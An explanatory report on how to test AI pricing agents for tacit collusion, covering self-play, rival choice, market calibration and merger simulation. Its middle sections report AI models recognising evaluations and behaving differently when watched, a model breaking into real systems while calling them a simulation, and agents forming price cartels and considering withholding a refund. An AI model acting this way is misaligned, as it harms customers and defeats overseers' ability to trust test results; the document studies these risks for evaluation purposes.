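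Changing the form of the information mattered a great deal, unlike changing the form of the answer, which made little difference. Shortening the agents' memory did not do the same, as agents that saw only the last five periods, in raw form, still charged about the monopoly price. The effect of hiding the rival's prices was less dependable than its average suggests, because prices ranged from about 1.59 to 1.89 across the five runs. Even in the most competitive version, prices stayed 4 per cent above the competitive price.

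The agents' notes fit this pattern. When agents saw raw histories and rival prices, nearly all their notes discussed how the rival might respond. When they saw summaries without rival prices, about one note in twenty discussed this, and most of the others were about which of their own prices had led to sales.

### Holding a price when the cheapest seller takes everything

In the harsher market, a firm that keeps its price above its rival's sells nothing, so price leadership should be much harder. Bichler and colleagues still observed it when a raw-history agent competed with a summary agent that updated every period.

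If both firms charge 0.36, each earns 130 per period. If one cuts its price by one step, to 0.347, it earns 247 and the other earns nothing. In a run where both agents could see each other's prices, the raw-history agent charged 0.36 in every one of the last 100 periods. The summary agent charged the same price in two thirds of those periods and 0.347 in the rest. On average, the raw-history agent earned about 87 per period and the summary agent about 169. The raw-history agent could have ended this pattern by starting a price war, but at competitive prices neither firm would have earned more than 13.

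The pattern changed when the summary agent could not see its rival's price. Its own sales showed that customers still bought at high prices, so it raised its price but stayed below the leader's. The leader then went for stretches without customers, undercut its rival for a while to win the market back, and returned to a high price. Bichler and colleagues call this cycle "anchor-and-harvest". The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, and the summary agent took 71 per cent of the profit.

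These are single runs, and which agent earns more can change. In a similar pairing, both agents set single prices, but one saw summaries and the other saw the raw history. The agent with summaries took 86 per cent of the profit when both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, while the raw-history agent took 96 per cent when both ran on GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning turned on. Such a test may predict a high price without predicting which firm will profit.

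### The same agent against different rivals

The most direct check on self-play is to change only the agent's opponent. Bichler and colleagues did this with the raw-history agent in the market of the worked example, with two to six runs per opponent. The agent charged about 1.97 against a copy of itself, 1.64 against the bandit algorithm Exp3 and 1.57 against the deep reinforcement learner PPO. Against a learner that calculated what every price would have earned, it charged 1.49, almost the competitive price.

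The agent charged a high price, 1.94, against a very simple program that started at the monopoly price and then always charged one step less than the agent's last price. The program follows the agent's price both up and down, so a high price is profitable for the agent. Much of the pricing software in use follows hand-written rules of this sort. A tester who replaced self-play with a sophisticated learner because it seemed more realistic could therefore see a low price in the test and a high one in a market full of simple undercutting rules.

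### Whether variety lowers prices

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile, but Lee concludes that such differences alone do not reduce it. Much of this disagreement arises because the experiments varied different things. Lee's sellers ran different models with the same goal and the same data. When Keppo and colleagues varied only the size of the model, they also found almost no change, 21 per cent instead of 22. Lee also cites *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), which found about as much collusion between models from different providers as between copies of one model, in a market where two firms chose quantities. Prices fell much more when Keppo and colleagues gave the sellers different goals or different data, or replaced one seller with a Q-learner.

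Two studies disagree about what happens when sellers have unequal data. Hiding rival prices from one seller reduced the overcharge to 7 per cent in the main experiment of Keppo and colleagues, but Bichler and colleagues found that high prices persisted in that situation. The difference in demand between the studies is unlikely to be the reason, because prices stayed high in the harsher market. Differences between the models are a more likely explanation. The better-informed DeepSeek agent used its data to undercut, whereas the better-informed Gemini agent kept restoring a high price. Prices also stayed high, at 2.09, when Keppo and colleagues switched to GPT-5 mini. However, the Gemini result comes from one run.

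The number of sellers is also a weak guide to collusion. If all the DeepSeek-R1 agents in the four-seller market charged the average price of 1.63, their profit gain was about 0.57. In Lee's four-seller markets where every agent used the same model, profit gains ranged from −0.15 to 0.79. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, three raw-history agents charged an average price of 0.26 and four settled at the monopoly price of 0.36, while prices in three-seller markets that combined raw-history and summary agents ended near 0.11. More sellers may well make collusion harder for a given agent, but the choice of agent can easily have a larger effect.

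Self-play does not always give the worst case, although it often overstates prices when the actual rivals are fast learners or have other goals. Lee's DeepSeek sellers reached a profit gain of 0.24 among themselves, which a supplier might report as reassuring. The same agents reached 0.87 when two of the four sellers ran Gemini.

### How many markets a test would have to cover

Lee tested 11 of the 35 market compositions possible when four sellers choose among four models. The 24 left out include every case in which three sellers use one model and the fourth uses another. Bichler and colleagues describe five set-ups for a language model. If each of Lee's models could run in each set-up, there would be 20 kinds of agent and 8,855 possible markets of four sellers. Lee's experiment took 176,000 calls to the models, so covering all of these markets in the same way would take about 142 million.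 Giving each kind of agent a choice of two prompts would raise the number of markets to 123,410, even with demand, costs and the number of sellers unchanged.

A firm that wants to test only its own agent can hold one of the four sellers fixed, which still leaves 1,540 combinations of rivals. Changing one thing at a time would shorten the list, but this is reliable only if each change has the same effect regardless of the other conditions. Hiding rival prices, for example, lowered prices on average when both sellers were alike but did not prevent high prices when applied to only one seller.

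Each market also needs many runs. Lee ran the market of two Gemini and two GPT sellers with identical settings ten times on one day in September 2026 and ten times the next day. The average profit gain was 0.05 on the first day and 0.65 on the second. Among eleven markets, one gap this large could be chance, but Lee could not rule out that a provider had changed its model overnight.

Since nobody can run every combination, a tester has to choose rivals that are likely to push prices in different directions. A reasonable set includes a copy of the agent, a hand-written rule that undercuts by one step, a fast learner, and a model that starts with a high price and then stops changing it. The tester should report the whole range of prices. For the raw-history agent, that range would have been from at most 1.49 to at least 1.97, and self-play would have shown only the top.

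## Whether agents behave in a test as they do in a real market

A tester could choose the right rivals, deployment set-up and demand formula and still get a wrong forecast, because the agent may act differently in a test than in a real market. This is hardly a problem with Q-learners, which receive only prices and profits and can't distinguish real customers from simulated ones. A language model also reads a prompt, which may make it obvious that the customers are simulated.

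A test result can be too reassuring if the model recognises the test and prices more competitively in it than it will after deployment. The same is true if the model later mistakes a real market for a simulation and acts more recklessly than it did in the test. Most of the evidence on these two problems comes from research on AI safety and computer security, not from pricing.

### Agents that recognise a test

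Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, says its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers its evaluators expect instead of acting as it would in daily use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also warns that more capable models may recognise evaluations and behave better only during them.

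The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the institute's findings by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that models also sometimes perform differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

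Testers may miss evaluation awareness when they read a model's written reasoning, because models now need to write less down. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit was about six minutes for the models AISI had tested before. A model that can reason this much without writing may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

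None of these findings concerns pricing. The closest pricing result is that the small DeepSeek model had a lower profit gain when its prompt mentioned government monitoring, and that drop could have been chance. But pricing tests are probably easy to recognise, because most reuse the market from the 2020 experiment. Many papers describe that market, and some of them are likely to be in the models' training text.

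Suppose two agents in that market each charge 1.50 when they recognise the test and 1.70 when they do not, and they recognise it in 80 per cent of runs. The average price in the test is then 1.54, about 5 per cent above the competitive price. In the real market they charge 1.70, 15 per cent above the competitive price. If the next version of the model recognised the test every time, the average test price would fall to 1.50, and the supplier could report an improvement even though the real market price would still be 1.70.

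Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a product that behaved differently in tests than in use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that software in the cars detected the laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, and investigators could look for it in the code. But a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, in which case investigators would have no such code to find.

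### Agents that take a real system for a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

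Anthropic's first account, published in July, largely accepted this explanation, but the September assessment casts doubt on it. The researchers showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the evidence came from real systems in only 1 per cent of its actions.

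The researchers also replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan and added signs that the system was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent, but it still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45 per cent. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped it from doing so. The model's talk of a simulation may therefore have been more a rationalisation than the cause of its decision.

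Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to reach this conclusion because many of their training environments are simulations. A pricing agent trained in simulated shops might keep this tendency in a real one. However, these incidents did not involve pricing, and the prompts described an exercise. A firm would have no reason to describe one when giving an agent control of real prices. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

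If a firm tells its agent in the real market that the customers are real, the prompt in the test must either differ from the market prompt or contain a false statement.

### Price-fixing in simulated businesses

Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI safety company Andon Labs, provides direct evidence on pricing. An agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It finds and negotiates with suppliers, decides what to stock and sets prices. The second version adds difficulties such as adversarial suppliers, and its main score averages five runs per model, as the research group Epoch AI explains. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

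The emails mean that Arena tests more than tacit collusion, since agents that agree on a price this way have formed an ordinary cartel.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 nevertheless finished behind both in profit.

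In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to price-fixing, a gap at least this large would still arise about one time in ten. Part of the gap may also come from Fable 5 sending about six times as many emails to other agents. But the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

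Fable 5 seems to have behaved worse because it believed it was in a simulation. It considered skipping a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) describes the payment as a refund for a defective item and says it is unclear whether such a test shows how an agent would treat a real customer. If an agent fixes prices only because it thinks nobody can be hurt, the test overstates the risk that it would do so in a real market.

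Andon Labs also speculates that what Fable 5 is willing to do may depend on how easily others could detect it. The model refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it, yet it lied to suppliers and colluded on prices. In that case, it might well collude in a real market, where tacit collusion is hard to detect.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an August experiment that is closer to the repeated pricing game. Three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit, sold goods that they all bought at a wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

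When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also calls this collusion. Matching prices would prove collusion only if the shared price were well above 10, because identical sellers in full competition would also charge the same price, close to 10.

Anthropic links the result to how similarly copies of a model behave. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of their work the same name. But similarity does not always help agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy, defected at the same time and earned little. Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

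### From the simulated vending machine to a real shop

Andon Labs has also put similar agents in charge of real businesses. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the two companies had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They told it in the prompt that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. By August 2025, agents were running seven real vending machines and setting the prices, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

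The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* recounts. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the project's second phase, which added shops in New York and London. By then the agent had a more powerful model and new tools, such as software for tracking customers, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

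Petersson describes a similar problem at a café in Stockholm, where an agent running on Gemini accepted a request for a 99 per cent discount. Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, which was much harder to manipulate and seemed to be doing better. But Gemini had run the café when its opening was attracting publicity, so the two models faced different demand.

The main similarity between the simulation and the real shops was that agents in both could stock a business, deal with suppliers and set prices for months. It is still unknown whether price-fixing carries over, because no rival agent competed on price in the real shops. The clearest difference was that real customers bargained prices down in ways that a demand formula does not include.

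*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* argues that simple simulations probably understate collusion, because real markets have stable competitors, regular seasons and lasting patterns of demand that make coordination easier. The shops show that real markets can also push prices down. How much this matters depends on the market, since few customers of a large online shop can haggle with its pricing agent.

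The café also shows how an agent can misread real data. When Andon Labs asked the GPT agent to justify the opening hours, it replied that they were the best ones because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. An agent that has only charged high prices could similarly take its lack of sales at low prices as evidence that high prices are best.

Events in a real business happen only once, so a single failure does not show how often that failure would recur. Andon Labs therefore copies a real business, including its accumulated records, and simulates its continuation many times. Petersson reports that agents in these simulations show much less sign of recognising that they are in one, especially in the first few turns.

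The company tried this after a Gemini agent at a real radio station played a song associated with Nazi marches. In 25 replays per model, Gemini 3.5 Flash played it about half the time and Grok 4.3 more than 90 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. A pricing test could start from a shop's sales records in the same way. But the customers and rivals would be simulated after that, so an inaccurate demand formula could still make the forecast wrong.

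### When a correct result goes out of date

A test can measure an agent correctly and still fail as a forecast if the agent changes afterwards. On 28 May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models. Twelve days later, the company reported that the newer Fable 5 had partly returned to the old behaviour. The Opus 4.8 result would therefore not have applied to a firm that switched to Fable 5 in June. Some proposed rules would void a certificate after such a change.

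The supplier may not notice the difference either. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with tasks that reward a model for accepting failure instead of breaking rules, and another version without them. The version without them did only slightly worse in the company's tests, within the usual variation between runs, and staff found it more usable, so Anthropic released it. After the incidents, the company concluded that removing those tasks had been a mistake. In a simulated version of the security exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

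A small change in what an agent reads can affect its behaviour as much as changing the model. In replays of another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 acted against a real company's website 69 per cent of the time. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. These results concern computer security, but one sentence in the prompt had a similarly large effect on the prices GPT-4 set.

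Instructions can also have less effect as a long run goes on. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when Anthropic reminded it of the limits of its task immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Similarly, early in one Vending-Bench run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run it considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization", which a shorter test might have missed.

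Anthropic is extending its own tests to thousands of turns, far more than the 300 periods in the pricing runs of Fish and colleagues. The length of a run also affects what an agent remembers. During the Mythos 5 incident, software twice condensed the model's record of earlier work to make room for more. Before the record was condensed the second time, the model almost never acknowledged, when asked, that its actions might affect real systems, but immediately afterwards it did so about 40 per cent of the time. A pricing agent that runs for months will also need its record condensed, so a test should run long enough for this to happen at least once.

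## Calibrating and validating the market model

If the simulated market is wrong, a pricing agent can reach a different price in a test than it will after launch, even if it behaves the same way in both. Its price depends on how customers respond, what a unit costs and when rivals can change their prices. A tester therefore has to choose a market model and find out how far to trust it.

### Three standards of proof

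An agent-based model specifies how each participant behaves, then simulates their interactions to show how the whole market behaves. The pricing simulations are agent-based models in which the sellers are learning programs or language models. A demand formula usually replaces individual customers.

Calibration, the easiest standard to meet, means choosing a model's parameters so that its output fits known data. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) adds that calibration should give the range of uncertainty around each parameter. For an online shop, a tester might adjust the quality of each product and $\mu$, which measures how different the products seem to customers, until the simulated sales match last year's. A good fit then proves little, because the tester chose the parameters to produce it.

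A market model is more impressive if it also reproduces a pattern that the tester did not use to set its parameters. Klein's Q-learners, choosing among 25 possible prices, produced the Edgeworth cycles that economists have observed at petrol stations. But Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole had already derived such cycles in 1988 from a model of fully rational firms, so the pattern cannot show that petrol stations learn as Q-learners do.

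Validation, the strictest standard, checks a model against data not used to build it. A tester could fit the model to sales from January to September and forecast October to December. The withheld months should include a substantial market change, such as a rival's exit or a jump in wholesale costs, because in a quiet quarter a model that always forecasts last month's prices would do just as well.

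The market in the worked example meets none of these standards, because its parameters do not come from any real market.

### The same agents under three demand formulas

In *How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion*, Sravon, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran the same agents in three textbook markets with two sellers. One was the logit market from the worked example. In the Hotelling market, the sellers stand at opposite ends of a street, and each customer buys from whichever is cheaper after adding the cost of the walk to the price. In the linear market, a seller loses the same number of sales each time it raises its price by a given amount.

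The researchers also added random demand shocks that the agents could not see. The table shows results for pairs of Q-learners without shocks and with strong, lasting ones. The price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Market | Monopoly profit above competitive profit | Price index: no shocks | Price index: strong shocks | Profit gain: no shocks | Profit gain: strong shocks |
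|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 51% | 0.36 | −0.92 | 0.36 | −2.99 |
| Hotelling | 25% | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Linear | 2% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 1.31 |

The apparent collapse of collusion in the logit result came from a rise in the competitive price, from 1.47 to 1.91. The average price hardly moved, from 1.63 to 1.66, so it was 11 per cent above the competitive level in one market and 13 per cent below it in the other. The competitive price rose because the shocks hit each seller's product separately, so in any one period customers saw the two products as more different than before. Raising $\mu$ from 0.25 to about 0.6 would have almost the same effect.

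Sravon and colleagues conclude that the agents failed to adapt to the shocks, but the experiment's design may explain much of this failure. The agents could choose prices only up to about 2, a range suited to the market without shocks, while the index values imply a monopoly price of about 2.18 under strong shocks. The runs also lasted only 10,000 periods, and about a quarter of the Q-learners' prices were still random in the periods measured. In the Hotelling and linear markets, the price index was close to 0.5, the value expected if agents picked at random from their list of prices. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the benchmark than about how fully trained Q-learners respond to shocks.

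In the linear market, the profit gain is almost useless as a measure of collusion. Monopoly profit is only 2 per cent above competitive profit, so a small change in earnings can move the profit gain from the competitive end of the scale to the monopoly end. With strong shocks, a simple search method called particle swarm optimisation had a profit gain of 1.11, although its prices were close to competitive.

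Comparisons between agents were somewhat more consistent. Without shocks, a deep reinforcement learner called DDPG had the highest profit gain in all three markets and particle swarm optimisation had the lowest. But DDPG ranked last in the logit market with strong shocks, so even the ranking can depend on how stable demand is.

### Demand that the agents can see

Many firms forecast demand before they set prices. This could make collusion harder, because undercutting a rival brings in the most profit when demand is high. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner showed in 1986 that very patient firms can still charge more in a boom. Less patient firms have to lower their boom prices to reduce the temptation to undercut.

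Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, simulated pairs of Q-learners that observed whether demand was high or low before each choice of price. Their products were identical and cost nothing to make, and the monopoly price was 3 when demand was low and 5 when it was high. With a discount factor of 0.96, the most common outcome, in 49 per cent of runs, was a single price that both agents charged whatever the demand. In those runs the price averaged 2.66 and the agents earned 81 per cent of monopoly profit, compared with 85 per cent in similar runs where demand never changed.

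With discount factors between about 0.70 and 0.85, the agents most often charged less in booms than in slumps, as the theory predicts for less patient firms. An investigator might mistake these low boom prices for competition.

The single price at high discount factors does not match the theory, and it depends on what the agents were programmed to remember. They remembered last period's prices but not its demand. When Ye added past demand to their memory, they still colluded, but a different pricing pattern became the most common. A test with constant demand might therefore come close to the right average profit for patient agents, but it could not show when customers would pay most.

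### Costs that fall after the test

Most pricing experiments keep costs fixed. In *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, Tadigotla (2026) trained pairs of Q-learners in the logit market and then cut the cost of a unit from 1.00 to 0.70. In the version where both sellers could reprice every period and saw each other's latest price, one seller passed on an average of 56 per cent of the saving and the other 44 per cent.

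Among the prices these agents can choose, the competitive price falls from 1.50 to 1.20, so competing sellers would have passed on the whole cost saving. The Q-learners passed on about half, and the overcharge grew by about 0.15. A test at the old cost would have missed this increase. Incomplete learning may partly explain it, since prices were still changing late in the evaluation in 882 of the 960 runs across all versions.

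### Sellers that reprice at different times

In most simulations, sellers change their prices simultaneously or take turns, but real shops usually do neither. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) simulates two Q-learners that reprice at random moments in the logit market. Whenever one changes its price, the other does so at the same moment with probability $q$.

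Here, "asynchronous" refers to when sellers change their prices. Asker and colleagues used the term differently, for learners that update only their table's estimate for the price they have just charged.

The effect of timing depended on what the agents knew about their rival:

- Agents that saw no rival prices earned more than the competitive profit when they moved together, but roughly the competitive profit at $q = 0$.
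- Agents that saw their rival's average price since their own last change needed a high $q$ to collude. At low values their profits were barely above those of agents choosing at random, and they hardly ever punished price cuts.
- Agents that saw their rival's current price still reached high profits at $q = 0$ and still punished price cuts.

Suppose the agents do not observe rival prices and can charge only a high or a low price. When both charge the low price, their estimates of its value gradually fall below their estimates for the high price. If they reprice together, both may switch to the high price at once and profit from it. If only one can switch, its rival is still charging the low price, so the agent earns little at the high price and abandons it. The researchers confirmed this by turning off simultaneous repricing partway through a run, after which the agents no longer returned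 to high prices together.

The results for agents that saw prices come from only ten runs per setting, but seeing current prices rather than average prices made a large difference. A standard test in which sellers set prices simultaneously would therefore overstate collusion if the real sellers set prices at different times and know only each other's average prices. The test would be less misleading for agents that read rivals' websites before every price change.

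Unlike demand, timing is fairly easy to measure. A firm can use price records to count how often its rivals change their prices at the same moment, and it knows which prices its own agent reads. Sometimes the law sets the timing, as in Western Australia, where petrol stations have had to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, since 2001.

### A decision missing from the model

A market model may also leave out a decision that sellers make. On Amazon, sellers set prices and bid for advertising space at the top of the search results. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) simulated Q-learners that made both decisions.

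Some shoppers find searching so tiresome that they look only at the first few products. The more such shoppers there are, the higher competing sellers bid for the top position, and they recover the cost through higher prices. The Q-learning agents learned to keep their bids low. When many shoppers searched this little, the savings on advertising outweighed the effect of weaker price competition, and prices ended up below the competitive level. The agents were still coordinating, but customers benefited and the platform lost advertising revenue.

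A test that left out advertising could therefore predict an overcharge where the agents would lower prices. Zhao and Berman also examined more than 2,000 search terms on Amazon and found relatively low prices where high search costs coincided with heavy use of pricing algorithms. This is consistent with their simulation but isn't a direct check, because they had to infer both the search costs and the use of algorithms from patterns in the data.

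### Estimating demand from real shoppers

A tester can replace the textbook demand formula with one estimated from sales. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, using clicks and purchases on a large e-commerce platform in March 2018. They chose five products that shoppers treated as close substitutes, with average prices between 52 and 72 yuan. The data covered 25,339 shoppers, 59 per cent of whom bought none of the five.

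In the estimated model, shoppers see all the prices, choose which products to inspect, and then buy one or none. Based on how many products people clicked on, the estimated cost of inspecting each one, in time and effort, was about 18.5 yuan.

The researchers then let pricing programs compete for these simulated shoppers. In one scenario, the best-selling seller used a Q-learner, and the three smallest sellers used a rule that set their prices one step below the lowest price set by any Q-learner. The remaining seller earned 4.9 per cent more with this rule than with a Q-learner.

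Wang and colleagues had found the same advantage for the simple rule in the logit market, so in this case the comparison between the two agents carried over from a textbook market to one based on real shoppers. But according to the paper's 2025 revision, when customers see little difference between the products, the rule and the Q-learner get into aggressive price cycles instead.

The simulated price levels are less reliable than this comparison because the researchers did not know the sellers' costs and inferred them by assuming that the observed prices were competitive. If two firms in the worked example were already colluding at 1.70, an analyst who made this assumption would infer a cost of 1.26 instead of 1.00 and report no overcharge, although customers were paying 15 per cent above the competitive price. A firm that tests its own agent knows its own costs but would still have to guess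 its rivals'.

The simulation also limited sellers to prices between the competitive price and the monopoly price, so none could charge less than the competitive price. It could compare a rule with a Q-learner, but it could not show whether the sellers would compete if lower prices were allowed.

The sales data also covered a limited range of prices. The sellers changed their prices about four times during the month, usually by 10 to 20 per cent. The model has to extrapolate how shoppers would respond to prices well outside that range. A test for collusion often depends on these extrapolated responses, because the agents may settle on prices that nobody has charged before.

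### Why a model that fits can still forecast badly

*A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* (Platt, 2019) describes a general weakness of agent-based models in economics. Modellers often adjust parameters by hand until the model reproduces a few known patterns, but a very large number of models can reproduce a similar number of them.

A model that matches sales data exactly may still give the wrong monopoly price. In the worked example, each firm sells about 47 units at the competitive price of 1.473. To fit the demand formula, a tester also needs to know how many people considered buying, including those who bought nothing, and sales records do not show this. If the tester assumes 110 potential customers instead of the correct 100, a model with $\mu$ at 0.27 and a quality of 1.77 fits the same prices, costs and sales exactly. But its monopoly price is 1.78 instead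 of 1.93, which lowers the overcharge at that price from 31 to 21 per cent.

*Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* warns that small errors in data can cause large errors in the calibrated parameters, especially when there are many parameters. In a market with five different sellers, the tester has to estimate a quality and a cost for each, which makes ten parameters before adding any for the rivals' software. More data would help only if it helped distinguish between the candidate models. A survey of people who looked at the products and did not buy would be more useful here than another year of sales records.

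Deploying the agent may also change parameters that were accurate last year. If prices start to move every few minutes, shoppers may learn to wait for a cut, and rivals may buy faster software. This problem is known as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. It is especially serious for pre-deployment tests, because past data cannot show how people will respond to an agent that has not yet set any prices.

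Tacit collusion also leaves few events to learn from. A high price may last because of how a rival would respond to a price cut, but while it lasts, nobody cuts prices and the response goes unobserved. If price wars broke out at random once every five years on average, two years of data would have about a two-in-three chance of containing none. The tester could then give the simulated rival almost any reaction to a price cut without contradicting the data.

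### Language models as simulated customers

Language models can also play the customers. They could haggle, as people did in the real shops run by Andon Labs' agents, and a tester could describe a new product to them before it has any sales history.

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review, accepts that language models may make simulated people more realistic. But it finds that researchers have not dealt adequately with validation, and argues that language models may make the problem worse. A tester can inspect a demand formula's few parameters and change them one at a time, but a language model is far more complex, and it is hard to tell why a simulated customer refused a price.

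According to the review *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), most studies that measured variation among simulated people found less than in human populations, which critics describe as a drift towards an "average persona". The results also depend on prompt wording and model version, as they do when language models set prices.

Too little variety in simulated shoppers' tastes would make a pricing test underestimate the competitive price, since $\mu$ depends on how much tastes differ. Suppose their tastes vary a fifth less than real shoppers' tastes, so that $\mu$ in the worked example falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The competitive price then appears to be 1.39 instead of 1.47. If the agents charge 1.70, the tester would report an overcharge of 22 per cent when the true figure is 15 per cent.

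Language models are therefore more promising for finding kinds of behaviour that a formula omits than for measuring how strongly people respond to prices. A tester can repeat the simulation with different prompts and model versions to see how far the results depend on them. Agreement between those runs would not show that the simulated customers are realistic. To show that, the simulation would have to reproduce how real sales changed after a past price change, without the tester having told the model what happened.

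### The track record of merger simulation

For decades, competition authorities have used simulations to forecast prices in particular markets when deciding whether to allow mergers. According to ProMarket, an economics publication based at the University of Chicago, the analyst usually chooses a demand formula and a form of competition, calibrates them with data from before the merger, and then computes what the firms would charge afterwards.

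Suppose three identical sellers in the worked example each charge the competitive price of 1.37, and two of them merge. If the merged firm raises the price of one product, some customers who leave that product will now buy its other one, so the firm loses less profit from the increase than it would have before the merger. The model forecasts that it will charge 1.54 for both products, a rise of about 12 per cent. The third seller then faces weaker competition and raises its price to 1.43, about 4 per cent. The forecast assumes that the merger does not reduce costs and that the two remaining firms do not collude.

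The size of the forecast depends heavily on which products customers see as substitutes. A simulation of a large merger in the Swedish painkiller market predicted that the merging firms would raise their prices by 34 per cent. In *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, Bjornerstedt and Verboven attribute this large figure partly to strong divisions within the market.

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations*, by Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, compares forecast and actual price changes after 101 mergers in packaged consumer goods. The forecast changes were typically larger than the actual ones, but the simulations were still more effective than structural presumptions, rules of thumb that treat a merger as harmful if it makes a market too concentrated.

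The sample includes only mergers that went ahead, which may explain part of the overprediction. If authorities block the mergers that look most harmful, the sample is most likely to be missing the cases where a high forecast would have been right. Cost savings from the mergers could also have kept prices below the forecasts.

Checking a forecast of a merger's effect on prices is difficult even after the merger, because nobody can observe what prices would have been without it. Aryal, Chattopadhyaya and Ciliberto (2025), in *Bridging Retrospective and Prospective Merger Analyses*, compared fares before and after three major US airline mergers and found the results fragile. When a forecast differs from the measured effect of a merger, part of the difference may come from errors in the measurement.

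Authorities had hoped that simulation would settle disputes between experts, as ProMarket explains. But merging firms can submit their own simulations. *Merger simulations in EU merger control* (Andrews and Ormosi, 2025) reviews 25 years of European cases, including the choices on which the Commission and the firms most often disagreed, and reports that the use of simulations has declined since the late 2010s.

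Testers of pricing algorithms can run the actual agent, whereas merger analysts must assume how managers will set prices. In most other respects, the testers' task is harder. Merger analysts usually estimate demand from the market they are studying, and they still tend to overpredict price changes. Most published pricing experiments use a textbook market, and the researchers must also forecast how the agents will learn and react to each other. They are therefore unlikely to predict the size of an overcharge more accurately than merger analysts predict price changes. The merger record better supports using simulations to decide which cases deserve attention.

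### Comparing the test market with the live market

Oxera's *The reality gap* proposes a way to check a sandbox without copying the whole market. It argues that a perfect copy of a large online platform would be too expensive and often technically impossible. Privacy rules may also force the platform to replace real customer records with synthetic ones. Oxera is an economics consultancy, so it has a commercial interest in a solution that requires economic analysis.

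Oxera suggests comparing which factors best predict an algorithm's decisions in the live market and in the sandbox. Its example is an online marketplace that may be favouring its own products in search results. An analyst measures how much each factor, such as price, seller reputation or ownership by the platform, helps to predict a product's position in the live rankings, then does the same in the sandbox. In Oxera's invented numbers, ownership by the platform has an importance of 0.35 in the live market but only 0.05 in the sandbox. The sandbox therefore fails to reproduce most of the favouritism, and an investigator should not rely on it to clear the company.

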